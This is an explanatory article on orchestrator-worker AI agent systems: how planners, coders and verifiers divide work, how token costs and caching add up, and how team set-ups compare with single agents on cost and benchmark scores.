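# Orchestrator-worker LLM agent systems: how planners, coders and verifiers share work, and what it costs

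## What an orchestrator-worker system is

An orchestrator-worker system is a group of AI agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task, hands the parts to other agents, the workers, and combines their results. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop that lets it use tools such as a web search or a command line. Developers build these systems for long jobs, such as adding features to software, researching a question across many sources, or analysing company filings. The orchestrator is also called the lead agent, main agent or supervisor, and many developers call the workers subagents. Some systems have three or four agents, but others are much larger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for its most capable generally available model, reports tests in which the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and in some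 cases more than a thousand.

### Calls, tokens and context

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation, an exchange known as a call. Software first converts the text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of one. The model then generates output tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

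The model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the software has to send everything relevant each time. All the text sent in one call is the model's context. In Codex, a lot of text comes before the user's request: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the project's own instructions and the current working directory.

A model's context window limits the combined length of its input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for its newest. Neither company allows more than 128,000 tokens of output per call. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, an effect known as context rot, so a text that fits in the window can still be too long to use well.

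### The agent loop and the single agent

To run a program, a model generates a tool call, a request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, carries out the request, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The first model call produces a command to print the file. The harness runs the command, and the second prompt is the whole first prompt followed by the model's reasoning, the command and the file's contents. Each model call, together with its tool call, is one step, and a single request can take hundreds of steps.

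Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the loop in symbols. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which begins as the task description. The model maps that history to an action aₜ, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness appends both:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

A single agent is one such loop with one history, and researchers use it as the baseline for evaluating teams. An agent that criticises and revises its own work still counts as single because it does both in the same loop with the same history.

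A single agent has a big advantage in that it doesn't have to relay what it has read to another agent. A file it opened at step 3 is still in its context, word for word, at step 40, as long as the history fits. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter summary, and even a single agent then works partly from that summary.

Current models also generate a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem before the answer or the next action. Users often never see the trace but still pay for it. Anthropic bills hidden reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says such tokens also take up room in the context window. Newer Claude models keep old traces in the history by default, so users pay for a trace once as output and again as input on later calls.

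### Why tokens have three prices

Providers charge different rates for input, for output, and for cached input, meaning context that the provider has already processed on an earlier call. These were the rates in November and early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, from *Compare models* and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
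|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| OpenAI's most capable model | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the hardware processes them differently. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the chip processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and stores intermediate results in the KV cache. In the second, it generates output one token at a time and must load the model's weights and the cache from memory for each token, so it spends most of that phase moving data. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook that the model rereads in full for each new token. A server can share each load of the weights among many users by generating their text at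 the same time, but it must load each user's cache separately. The cache also grows in proportion to the length of the input, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out, so a long context makes every output token more expensive.

None of this explains why the ratio is exactly five. All four models have the same ratio even though their prices span an eightyfold range, which suggests that the exact figure is a convention for pricing a real difference in cost.

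Providers can discount cached input because each prompt in the loop begins with the whole of the previous one, so they can reuse the stored results and process only what is new. The match must be exact from the first token, and any change forces the provider to recompute everything after it. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PrivateGPT, a tool for asking questions about private documents. Its developers had put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the top of the prompt, so no two prompts began alike and the cache never helped. The program still gave correct answers, so the fault was visible only in the bill. Of the 120 caching faults the researchers collected from ten popular open-source agent systems, 108 were silent in this way.

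The sums at stake are large because a long loop resends so much. Take an agent with an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens, and let every step add 2,000 tokens to its history: 500 from the model and 1,500 from tools. The fiftieth prompt is 108,000 tokens long. All fifty together come to 2.95 million, since the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. (For k steps that each add d tokens to an opening prompt of P tokens, the input is kP + dk(k − 1)/2.)

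At the rates for OpenAI's most capable model, that input costs $23.60 without caching. If every possible cache match succeeds, it costs about $2.20: 108,000 new tokens at $10 per million, the rate for writing to the cache, and 2.84 million cached tokens at $0.40 per million. The 25,000 output tokens add $1 in either case. Actual savings tend to be smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), which tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks, measured reductions in total cost of 41% to 80%. Cached text still takes up as much of the context window as any other text.

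### From one loop to several

A team has more than one loop, each with its own history. Kim and colleagues sort teams by who messages whom. In the orchestrator-worker arrangement, which they call centralized, workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator, over one or more rounds. Independent agents work on the task without contact, and a final step merges their answers. Peer agents message one another directly, usually in rounds of debate, with none in charge. A hybrid keeps the orchestrator but also lets some workers message one another.

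Besides passing messages, an orchestrator-worker system needs a way to decide how to combine the workers' results, whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, what information to keep between rounds, and when to stop. Developers can set the order of roles and checks in advance (a fixed workflow) or let the orchestrator choose during the run whether, when and how to create workers (dynamic delegation).

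According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the orchestrator often does part of the work itself. In Claude Code, the company's coding tool, the main agent edits files and sends out subagents to search a large codebase. Workers in an orchestrator-worker system start with an empty history, complete one bounded assignment, return a result and end. Anthropic reserves the name "agent teams" for workers that persist across many assignments and build up knowledge of their area.

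A team differs from the single-agent baseline mainly in that each worker starts with a fresh context. A worker can read fifty files and return one paragraph, and only that paragraph enters the orchestrator's context. Agents must compress what they know into messages, which loses information, and Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". A team can also make more calls. If each agent may take k steps, a single agent makes at most k calls, while n workers directed over r rounds can make up to r × n × k, plus the orchestrator's own.

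### One feature, five agents

Suppose an online shop wants to email customers when their orders ship and let them turn the emails off. The code is in a repository, the shared store of a project's files. An orchestrator takes the request and assigns it to a planner, two coders and a verifier. Each of these four workers has a role, which is a fixed job defined by its prompt, tools and permissions.

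| Agent | Reads | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The shop's request, the project's instructions, each worker's result | Assignments to the workers, then a report to the shop |
| Planner | The request and whatever existing code it opens | A specification, saved as a file, and a short summary |
| Coder A | The specification and the server code that handles orders and email | Changed files and a note on the changes |
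| Coder B | The specification and the code for the customer's settings page | Changed files and a note on the changes |
| Verifier | The specification, the changed files and the test results | Acceptance, or a list of faults with file and line |

The set-up follows patterns in Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). The planner can read the repository but not change it. Its specification is the handoff, meaning what one agent passes to another, and because it is a file, both coders can work from the same wording. The coders run at the same time and edit separate files, since two agents changing one file are likely to conflict. The verifier can read code and run tests but cannot edit. It does not see the conversation that led to the code, so it does not inherit the coders' assumptions. If it finds faults, the orchestrator sends the verifier's list of them to the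 relevant coder to fix.

Suppose the shop's existing email function silently discards any message to a customer who has not confirmed their address. The planner finds this in the twentieth file it opens. If the specification mentions it, both coders have the information. If the planner leaves it out as a detail, coder A writes code that calls the function correctly, but emails to unconfirmed customers are never sent. The verifier, working from the same specification, may have no reason to test for this. A single agent that had opened the file would still have the function in its context when it wrote the new code. However, it would also have the other nineteen files in its context for every later call, while each coder in the team starts from a page or two of specification.

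It is hard to say whether a team of agents should build this feature. Anthropic's guide recommends subagents for work in distinct phases with clear handoffs, and advises against them where each step needs the full output of the steps before it. Planning, coding and checking a new feature fits both descriptions. The choice in such cases depends on three questions. How much does dividing the work add in tokens, waiting time and errors between agents? On which tasks does a team do better than a single agent with the same budget? And how much of a system built for one kind of task, such as adding features to a shop's website, still works when its developers use it for another, such as financial research?

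## How work is divided among planners, coders and verifiers

A team of agents has to split the task, assign the parts, brief the workers, carry out the work, return the results, combine them, revise the plan if something fails, and stop. Developers can set how each step is decided in code, give instructions for it in a prompt, or leave it to the model during the run. Code applies the same rule every time. The model will probably follow instructions in a prompt, but it may not. When a decision is left to the model, it can take into account what the agents have found so far, which developers could not know in advance.

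### One task, stage by stage

*BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework from the car maker BMW in which planning, execution and verification always come in that order. The framework is easy to follow because almost every stage has its own component. Suppose it receives the online shop's request for shipping emails that customers can turn off.

The planner makes a single model call and has no tools, so it divides the work without opening any files. Following its prompt, the model chooses the tasks and lists them with their dependencies in JSON, a text format that code can read. For the shop, it might list four tasks: (1) find out how the site handles orders and email, (2) write the server code that sends the email, (3) add a switch to the settings page, and (4) join the two and test them. Tasks 2 and 3 depend on task 1, and task 4 depends on tasks 2 and 3.

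Code then puts the tasks in a queue and releases each one when everything it depends on is complete. Tasks 2 and 3 therefore become available together. A component called the matcher picks the agents for each task by a simple rule, such as going down a list, or by asking a model.

Each worker starts from a brief, its written instructions. Here the brief comes from a template with a persona, an objective and tool descriptions. Code fills in the task and adds relevant results from earlier tasks. It can also shorten the tool list, for example by keeping only tools whose descriptions resemble the task. The coder's brief includes information about the discarded emails only if the result of task 1 mentions them.

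The worker runs the usual loop of reasoning, tool call and result. The model decides when the work is finished and then generates a set phrase prescribed in its prompt. Code checks for that phrase after every call and ends the loop when it appears. In this example, combining the results is task 4, and it happens only because the planner listed it.

Finally, the verifier receives only the original request and the finished result. Crawford and colleagues withheld the plan and any partial results to avoid biasing its judgement. The verifier returns true or false, and false sends the workflow back to planning. Other systems replan earlier. In *CodeAgents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), a failed tool call activates a separate replanner, which receives the failed instruction and the context of the error and writes a new plan from that point on.

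The model supplies the plan, the work and the verdict in a system like BMW's, while code fixes the order in which they come.

### Software companies and conversations

The best-known fixed workflows of 2023 gave agents the job titles of a software company. In MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues, the agents worked in sequence, passing documents from one to the next. A product manager turned the user's request into a list of requirements, an architect designed the files and interfaces, and a project manager divided the design into tasks. An engineer then wrote the code, and a quality-assurance engineer tested it. Each document had to follow a template for its type. Agents put their documents in a shared pool, and each role took the ones relevant to it.

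ChatDev, by Qian and colleagues, handled similar work through conversations between pairs of agents. One agent in each pair gave instructions and the other carried them out. During code review, for instance, a reviewer pointed out faults and a programmer fixed them. The conversation ended when the code stopped changing or after ten rounds. ChatDev also had agents ask their partners for missing details before answering, which a worker given only a document cannot do.

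The developers of both systems fixed the roles and their order before any user made a request, so a short script went through the same sequence of jobs as a large program.

AutoGen, a Microsoft framework from the same year, let developers arrange agents in other ways by defining conversations between them. In the simplest arrangement, an assistant agent writes code, and a second agent runs it and sends back the output until the assistant ends the exchange. In a group chat, a manager selects the next speaker, often by asking a model, and forwards each message to everyone. The group chat loosened the fixed order, but it also meant that every agent read the same growing conversation, so they had largely the same context despite their different instructions.

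### Magentic-One's two ledgers

Microsoft researchers built Magentic-One on AutoGen in 2024. It has an orchestrator and four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads local files, one writes code and one runs it. The orchestrator keeps two written records called ledgers.

The task ledger contains the facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses, and a plan. In the progress ledger, the model records whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which worker should act next, and what instruction that worker should get.

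The system uses them as follows:

1. The orchestrator fills in the task ledger, and code sets a stall counter to zero.
2. The orchestrator fills in the progress ledger. If the task is complete, go to 5.
3. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, code adds one to the counter. If the counter is now above two, go to 4. Otherwise the chosen worker receives its instruction, acts and reports back. Return to 2.
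4. The orchestrator works out what went wrong and rewrites the facts and the plan. Code clears the workers' histories and resets the counter. Return to 2.
5. The orchestrator reads the record of the run and writes the final answer.

Suppose the browser worker keeps failing to open a company's annual report. After the third stall, the orchestrator writes a new plan, perhaps to look for the figures in a stock-exchange filing. Code can also end the run at a time limit or after a set number of rounds, and the orchestrator then gives its best guess.

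The loops and the counter are written in code, the five questions are in a prompt, and the model generates the answers. The model has much more control than in MetaGPT because it chooses the next worker and writes the instruction each time. But the same four workers are available for every task, and they act one at a time.

### Three ways to delegate during a run

Coding agents in 2026 can create workers as they need them, as Anthropic's web research system already did in 2025. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* gives a reason for the change: a workflow written in advance tends to be generic because it has to work for every edge case, while a model can now write one for the task at hand. The model does not always decide alone whether to delegate, though. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex delegates when the user asks or the project's instructions call for it.

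*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the mechanisms in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding agent. The mechanisms differ mostly in what the orchestrator does while its workers run.

**Codex** lets the orchestrator start a worker and continue without waiting for it. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example in which the orchestrator starts an analyser to study a program's interfaces and a builder to implement them. The orchestrator waits for the analyser, then sends a message to the builder, which is already working. In the shop's case, an orchestrator could tell coder A about the unconfirmed addresses this way, halfway through the job.

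OpenAI offers a similar mechanism to outside developers through its API. An agent can take six actions: create a worker, send it a message, give it a further task, wait for updates, interrupt a worker, or list all the agents and their status. Workers can also create workers. When an agent creates a worker, it chooses how much of its own history to copy into the worker's context. Copying everything prevents the loss of a detail like the email function's behaviour, but it also copies the clutter.

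A Codex worker sends its result to the orchestrator as soon as it finishes, even if other workers are still running. The orchestrator can then use the result, reassign the worker or change the plan. It can also wait for all the workers to finish, and OpenAI advises users to state in their request whether it should.

**Claude Code** can also start single subagents, but for larger jobs the model writes a program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes it as a JavaScript script that creates the workers, passes results between them and contains any loops and branches. One command in the script starts a worker, another starts a worker for each item in a list, and a third runs several workers at the same time and waits for all of them to finish, at a point called a join.

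For the shop, the script might start a planner, run the two coders in parallel, and start a verifier once both finish. If the verifier lists faults, the script could send them back to the coders and repeat until the list is empty or three rounds have passed. The model decides all of this before the first worker starts, and code then carries it out.

The script can require a worker to return its result in a fixed format, such as a list of file names. If the output still has the wrong format after five attempts, the call fails. Intermediate results stay in the script's variables, so only the final answer enters the orchestrator's context, which saves a lot of context space with a hundred workers. However, the orchestrator does not react to a surprising result midway unless the script provides for it. A larger change of plan needs a new or edited script. For one request, Claude Code may write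 several scripts in a row to understand the code, change it and check it.

Users can save a script that the model wrote for one task and run it again on other inputs as a fixed workflow.

Kimi Code's AgentSwarm tool takes a template and a list. The template might be an instruction to implement one command of a program, and the list would name the commands. The tool turns each item into a brief for a worker, starts the whole batch of workers, waits for them to finish, and gives the orchestrator one ordered report.

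Li and colleagues traced a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequence data. The orchestrator studied the original program and wrote the shared code first. At 17.5 minutes it divided 22 commands among 20 workers, all of which started within 11 seconds. Each worker received its source files and the shared interface, and had to compare its output with the original program's. Two workers reported finishing, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the orchestrator did not use their work because it was waiting for the full batch. It had assumed that workers could run for two hours. The run ended at 40 minutes with 18 workers unfinished, some commands missing and no final integration. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

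The wrong time limit was the model's mistake, and waiting for the whole batch made its effects worse. An orchestrator that received each result as it arrived could have started testing at minute 22.

| Stage | Codex | Claude Code workflow | Kimi Code AgentSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and assigning | Model, one worker at a time | Model, in a script written beforehand | Model, as a list of items |
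| Brief | Model writes each one | Script fills in wording by the model | Template plus one item |
| While workers run | Orchestrator can work and send messages | Script starts and joins workers | Orchestrator waits |
| Return of results | One by one | Into the script's variables | One report for the batch |
| Integration | Model | Script, or a worker that it starts | Model |
| Replanning | Model, after any result | Branches in the script, or a new script | Model, after the batch |
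| Stopping | Model | Conditions in the script, with a cap of 1,000 workers | Model, after the batch |

Codex starts workers earlier than Claude Code and Kimi Code do, and uses fewer of them. Li and colleagues ran each agent on 354 coding tasks. In runs that used workers, Codex started its first after a median of 4.0% of the run, compared with 22.1% for Claude Code and 26.0% for Kimi Code, because the latter two prepare a whole set of assignments before starting any workers. On the hardest tasks in LoopsBench, a test of long software projects, Claude Code created an average of 134 workers per task, with an average peak of 25 at once. Kimi Code created 67, with an average peak of 37. Codex's average peak never exceeded three on any group of tasks.

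Each agent ran on its own company's model, so differences between the models probably account for part of these gaps. Li and colleagues also read the source code or workflow scripts, which explain the order of events. For example, Codex's tool returns control as soon as one worker starts, while Kimi Code's instructions put exploration before the batch.

### Which reasons for specialisation need roles

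Developers give six main reasons for dividing work among specialised agents: to keep contexts separate, run tasks in parallel, give each agent fewer tools, avoid conflicting instructions in one prompt, restrict permissions, and use cheaper models for easy parts. Multiple copies of the same agent can achieve several of these goals.

Separate contexts keep clutter such as test logs away from the orchestrator, and this works just as well when the worker is a copy of the orchestrator as when it is a specialist. Copies also work just as well as specialists for parallel work. The 20 workers on seqtk all did the same job on different commands, and OpenAI tells every agent in its API's instructions that its teammates are equally capable and have the same tools. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a system of up to 300 subagents with no predefined roles.

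Agents with separate contexts can still share files. In another OpenAI service for building agents, the orchestrator and its workers share one file system, so coders working in parallel need separate files or separate copies of the project, whatever their roles.

Crawford and colleagues point out that models choose tools less accurately when they have many options, so a shorter list can help. Their framework filters the tools for each task, so a shorter list does not strictly require a worker with a permanent role. A single agent could also receive a new list for each phase of its work, but tool definitions come near the start of the context, so each change would invalidate the cache. Workers with different lists avoid this because each can keep the same list throughout.

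A better argument for separate roles is that some instructions conflict. OpenAI's examples for Codex include an explorer agent that should avoid proposing fixes unless asked, and another agent that should make the smallest defensible fix. A single agent with both instructions would have to work out which one applies. Using two agents requires separate contexts and different prompts, but the roles don't have to be predefined, because an orchestrator can write the prompts for a single job. Yang and colleagues also argue that errors are more likely to compound when planning, solving and checking happen in one sequence. However, their experiments compare pseudocode prompts with ordinary-language ones, so they do not test whether dividing the roles helps.

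Some roles differ in little more than their prompts. When Codex's subagents became generally available in March 2026, Willison wrote in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that it was unclear how the built-in "worker" agent differed from the "default" one. OpenAI describes "worker" as focused on execution and "default" as a general-purpose fallback.

Giving workers different permissions requires distinct roles, or at least distinct settings for each worker. A prompt can include an instruction not to edit the code, but only the harness can prevent a verifier from doing so. Moonshot AI's *Agents and Subagents* lists three types of worker for Kimi Code. The coder can write files and run commands, the planner can only read and search, and the explorer has no tools for writing files but can still run commands. Commands can also change files, so keeping the explorer read-only depends partly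 on its instructions and on the user, who has to approve commands. Codex can run a custom agent in a read-only sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the harness. But if the user loosens the permissions during a session, Codex applies the looser ones to new workers, even if a worker's own file sets a stricter default.

Using cheaper models also requires different settings for each worker. OpenAI suggests its smaller models for scanning files and for clear, repetitive jobs, and its strongest for ambiguous work with many steps. The price gap between GPT-6 Luna and the company's most capable model is eightyfold, so the savings on a large search could be considerable. Codex and Claude Code can assign a different model to each worker, but OpenAI's API mechanism can't, because all the agents in a request share one model.

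The shop's two coders have the same role but work in separate contexts, because only their briefs differ. The planner and the verifier need roles of their own if the shop wants the harness to stop them from changing its code.

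## Where the extra tokens go

Giving each worker its own context can lower a team's bill, because each call resends a shorter history. It can also raise the bill, because several workers may read the same files, and every brief and report gives some agent more to read. Whether the team reads more in total than a single agent depends largely on how many steps the workers take.

### How the input adds up

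Because an agent resends its history on every call, its input over k steps follows the formula given earlier, where P is the length of its opening prompt and d is the number of tokens that each step adds:

kP + dk(k − 1)/2

With an opening prompt of P = 5,000 tokens and d = 2,000 tokens added to its history at each step, an agent that takes 60 steps reads 3.84 million tokens. Only 300,000 of them come from rereading the prompt, and the rest come from rereading the history.

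Real runs can be larger than this. In a coding test published on LogRocket's blog, a single agent built a software module in 123 steps for $7.71. It read 9.84 million tokens from the cache and generated 73,109, a ratio of about 135 to 1. Its prompts averaged about 80,000 tokens. The formula gives the same average for an agent with 5,000 tokens of instructions that adds about 1,200 tokens per step.

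### When splitting saves tokens

Now suppose three workers each do a third of the 60-step job in 20 steps, and an orchestrator takes 10 steps to brief them and combine their results. Each worker reads 480,000 tokens and the orchestrator reads 140,000. The team reads 1.58 million tokens in total, 59% fewer than the single agent, even though it takes ten more steps. It reads fewer tokens because each agent's history is shorter. A worker's last prompt is 43,000 tokens long, compared with 123,000 for the single agent.

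This assumes that the job splits cleanly, so that no worker needs to know what another has found. In the online shop, both coders may need to find out how the site stores a customer's preferences, and neither can see the other's history. If rediscovering what the others know doubles each worker's steps to 40, each worker reads 1.76 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as before. The team then reads 5.42 million, 41% more than the single agent.

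The break-even point comes from setting the two totals equal:

3 × [5,000k + 1,000k(k − 1)] + 140,000 = 3,840,000

The break-even point is about 33 steps per worker, so each worker can spend up to 13 steps on rediscovery before the team loses its token advantage.

Duplicated context can also cancel the saving, even if the workers take no extra steps. If every worker starts with the same background material, such as a product specification, each one resends it on all 20 of its calls. The team's saving of 2.26 million tokens works out to about 38,000 for each of the 60 worker steps, so adding that many tokens to every worker's opening prompt would cancel it. A long specification and a few source files could easily add that much.

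Splitting work among agents can save tokens, but in practice teams usually use more. gu-log (2026) reports that Anthropic's January 2026 guide puts their token use at three to ten times that of a single agent. The guide attributes the increase to duplicated context, messages between agents and handoff summaries.

### What caching does to the comparison

So far every input token has counted the same, but providers charge much less for cached ones. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, its main model for long coding jobs, at $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the cache, $0.20 for reading from it and $20 for output. Suppose that the model itself generates 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, and that every possible cache match succeeds. The example then costs:

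| Set-up | Total steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 60 steps | 60 | 3.84 million | $15.96 | $1.96 |
| Three workers, 20 steps each | 70 | 1.58 million | $7.02 | $1.75 |
| Three workers, 40 steps each | 130 | 5.42 million | $22.98 | $3.69 |

Caching makes every arrangement cheaper, but it helps the single agent most, because resending a long history is that agent's main expense and caching removes most of it. The team with 20-step workers costs 56% less than the single agent without caching, but only 11% less with it. The remaining cost comes mainly from text that an agent reads for the first time and text that it generates, and a team has more of both. The single agent writes 123,000 tokens to the cache, while the two teams write 152,000 and 272,000.

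When measured in dollars with caching, the break-even point also drops, to about 22 steps per worker. That leaves each worker room for two steps of rediscovery, down from 13. A team can therefore use fewer tokens than a single agent and still cost more.

Cached input has also been getting cheaper, which further reduces the benefit of short histories. Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 with a cached rate 60% below its predecessor's $0.50, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

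The figures in the table hold only if caches never expire. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and a one-hour cache costs $8 per million tokens to write. An orchestrator that waits ten minutes for its workers without making a call will lose a five-minute cache. On its next call, it has to write its whole history again at $5 per million tokens, 25 times the price of reading it. A single agent can also lose its cache, for example during a long test run, but orchestrators wait routinely.

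Some providers charge more for long prompts, which favours teams. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, costs five times as much on any call with a prompt of more than 100,000 tokens, even if most of that prompt is cached. The single agent in the example passes this threshold at step 49. Its last 12 steps cost about 10 cents, twice as much as the first 48 together, for a total of 14 cents. The team with 20-step workers would cost 5 cents. The team with 40-step workers would cost 12 cents, still less than the single agent, because none of its prompts reaches 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* for September 2026 also doubled the input rate of GPT-6 Astra for long contexts. Anthropic's larger current models, including Opus 5.5, have one rate for prompts of any length.

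### Messages and shared documents

In the example, the orchestrator had ten steps no matter how much the workers reported. In a real team, the number of tokens used for messages depends on how many agents there are and which agents send messages to which others.

In an orchestrator-worker system, messages form a star with the orchestrator at the center. A round with n workers takes n briefs and n reports, or 2n messages. If n peers all write to one another instead, a round takes n(n − 1) messages. Both arrangements need six messages when n is 3, but when n is 20, the star needs 40 and the all-to-all arrangement needs 380.

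The recipient also rereads each message on every later call. A 1,000-token report that reaches an agent with 30 steps left adds 30,000 tokens to its total input. In a star arrangement, the orchestrator does most of this rereading, and its history grows by 20,000 tokens if 20 workers each send such a report. In the all-to-all arrangement, each of the 20 agents receives 19,000 tokens per round, or 380,000 across the team.

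A star uses fewer messages but makes it harder for workers to learn from one another. As Anthropic points out in its guide to coordination patterns, a discovery that matters to another worker has to travel back through the orchestrator. That takes two messages and at least one orchestrator step. If the orchestrator doesn't pass it on, the other worker may spend steps finding the same thing. Agents that write to a shared store can see each other's findings directly, but Anthropic warns that they can also fall into loops, where they keep replying to each other's notes and using tokens without getting closer to an answer.

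Shared documents can use more tokens than messages. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) considers systems that insert the full text of a shared document into every agent's prompt at every step. The total number of tokens inserted is the number of agents times the number of steps times the length of the document. With five agents, 50 steps and a plan of 8,192 tokens, the total is 2.05 million tokens, nearly all of them text that the agents have already read.

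How much money this wastes depends on whether the plan changes. At Opus 5.5's rates, 2.05 million tokens cost about $0.41 from the cache and $8.19 as ordinary input. Each edit incurs the higher rate for everything after it in the agents' prompts, including the rest of the plan. Parakhin notes that many current systems avoid the problem by giving agents a document's name and letting them open it when they need it.

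Estimates of total duplication vary with what researchers count. Parakhin cites measurements in which 86% of tokens were duplicates in teams without a hierarchy, and 72% in teams whose agents worked in sequence. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (Dubey, 2026) reports 29% to 38% for five-agent code review, but it counts only context that agents receive and do not act on. A duplicate isn't always waste, since two coders may both need the same specification.

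### Fifty web apps, with and without a team

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), from the AI model evaluation company Vals AI, is the most useful recent measurement of these costs. Vals AI had agents build 50 complete web applications, each from a written product specification. Browser agents then tested each app by clicking through it, and the score was the average share of tests passed across the 50 apps. Building a web app divides naturally into work on a database, a server, an interface and deployment. It also exposes poor coordination, because parts that do not fit together fail the tests.

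Vals AI tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two reasoning-effort settings, with each model working both as a single agent and as a team. In a team, the orchestrator could run up to five workers at once, and the workers could not create workers of their own. Both orchestrators received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and integrate and verify the result. The task prompt, sandbox and grading were the same for teams and single agents. Each of the eight set-ups ran once on all 50 apps.

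| Model and effort | Set-up | Score | Mean cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
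| Opus 5.5, max | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Opus 5.5, max | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

With Sol, the teams cost 2.5 times as much as the single agents at medium effort and 1.8 times as much at max effort. With Opus, they cost 2.2 times as much at medium effort and 5.1 times as much at max effort. One of Opus's max-effort teams ran out of time while it was still checking its work. Vals AI estimated the cost of that app at $189 and included that estimate in the mean.

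Only one of the four score differences was statistically significant. Sol's medium-effort team gained 7.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005). A gap at least that large would appear about once in 200 such comparisons if teams and single agents were equally good. The result would remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons.

In the other comparisons, Sol at max effort gained 1.4 points (interval −1.7 to +4.5), Opus at medium effort lost 0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) and Opus at max effort gained 3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3). The last interval includes gains larger than Sol's, so the test does not show that the most expensive team was useless. The three single agents that gained little from a team also had less room to improve, since they already scored about 90%.

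Vals AI attributes most of the extra spending to cached input, because each worker resends the specification and its own work so far on every call. At max effort, Opus's workers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and the orchestrator read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

The team as a whole read about 4.4 times as many cached tokens as the single agent. In the worked example, workers that took twice as many steps as planned raised cached reading by a factor of only 1.4. So Opus's workers must have taken many more steps than an even split of the work would need, carried much larger contexts, or both.

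Cached reading explains only part of the increase in cost. The additional 186 million tokens cost about $37 at Opus 5.5's rate, but the mean cost per app rose by $98. The token counts are medians and the costs are means, so a few very expensive apps could account for part of the gap. Cache writes, which are priced at 25 times the rate of reads, could account for more of it, as could output. At the previous Opus model's rate of $0.50 per million tokens, the same additional reading would have cost $93.

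The two orchestrators also organised their teams differently. The Sol orchestrator usually split the app among parallel workers within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. The Opus orchestrator usually first wrote a shared contract specifying how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Opus's max-effort team took 2.3 times as long as its single agent, while Sol's finished 11 minutes sooner than its single agent. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns of a similar problem, that workers that run one after another cost as much as a team but are no faster.

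Raising Sol's effort level improved its score more than adding a team did. A single Sol agent gained 11.4 points going from medium to max effort, but at max effort it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while Sol's medium-effort team scored 84.9% for about a dollar less.

These comparisons do not show whether dividing the work is what improved Sol's score. No single Sol agent in the study matched the team's cost of $3.07. A straight line between Sol's two single agents gives about 83.5% at that cost, 1.4 points below the team, but this is a rough estimate. If the first extra dollar of reasoning helps more than the last, a single agent at $3.07 would score above the line and might match the team.

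### Anthropic's research system

The same uncertainty applies to the best-known result in favour of teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. An orchestrator plans the research and saves its plan to memory, then creates workers that search different parts of the question in parallel. It reads their findings and decides whether to create more workers. When it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations.

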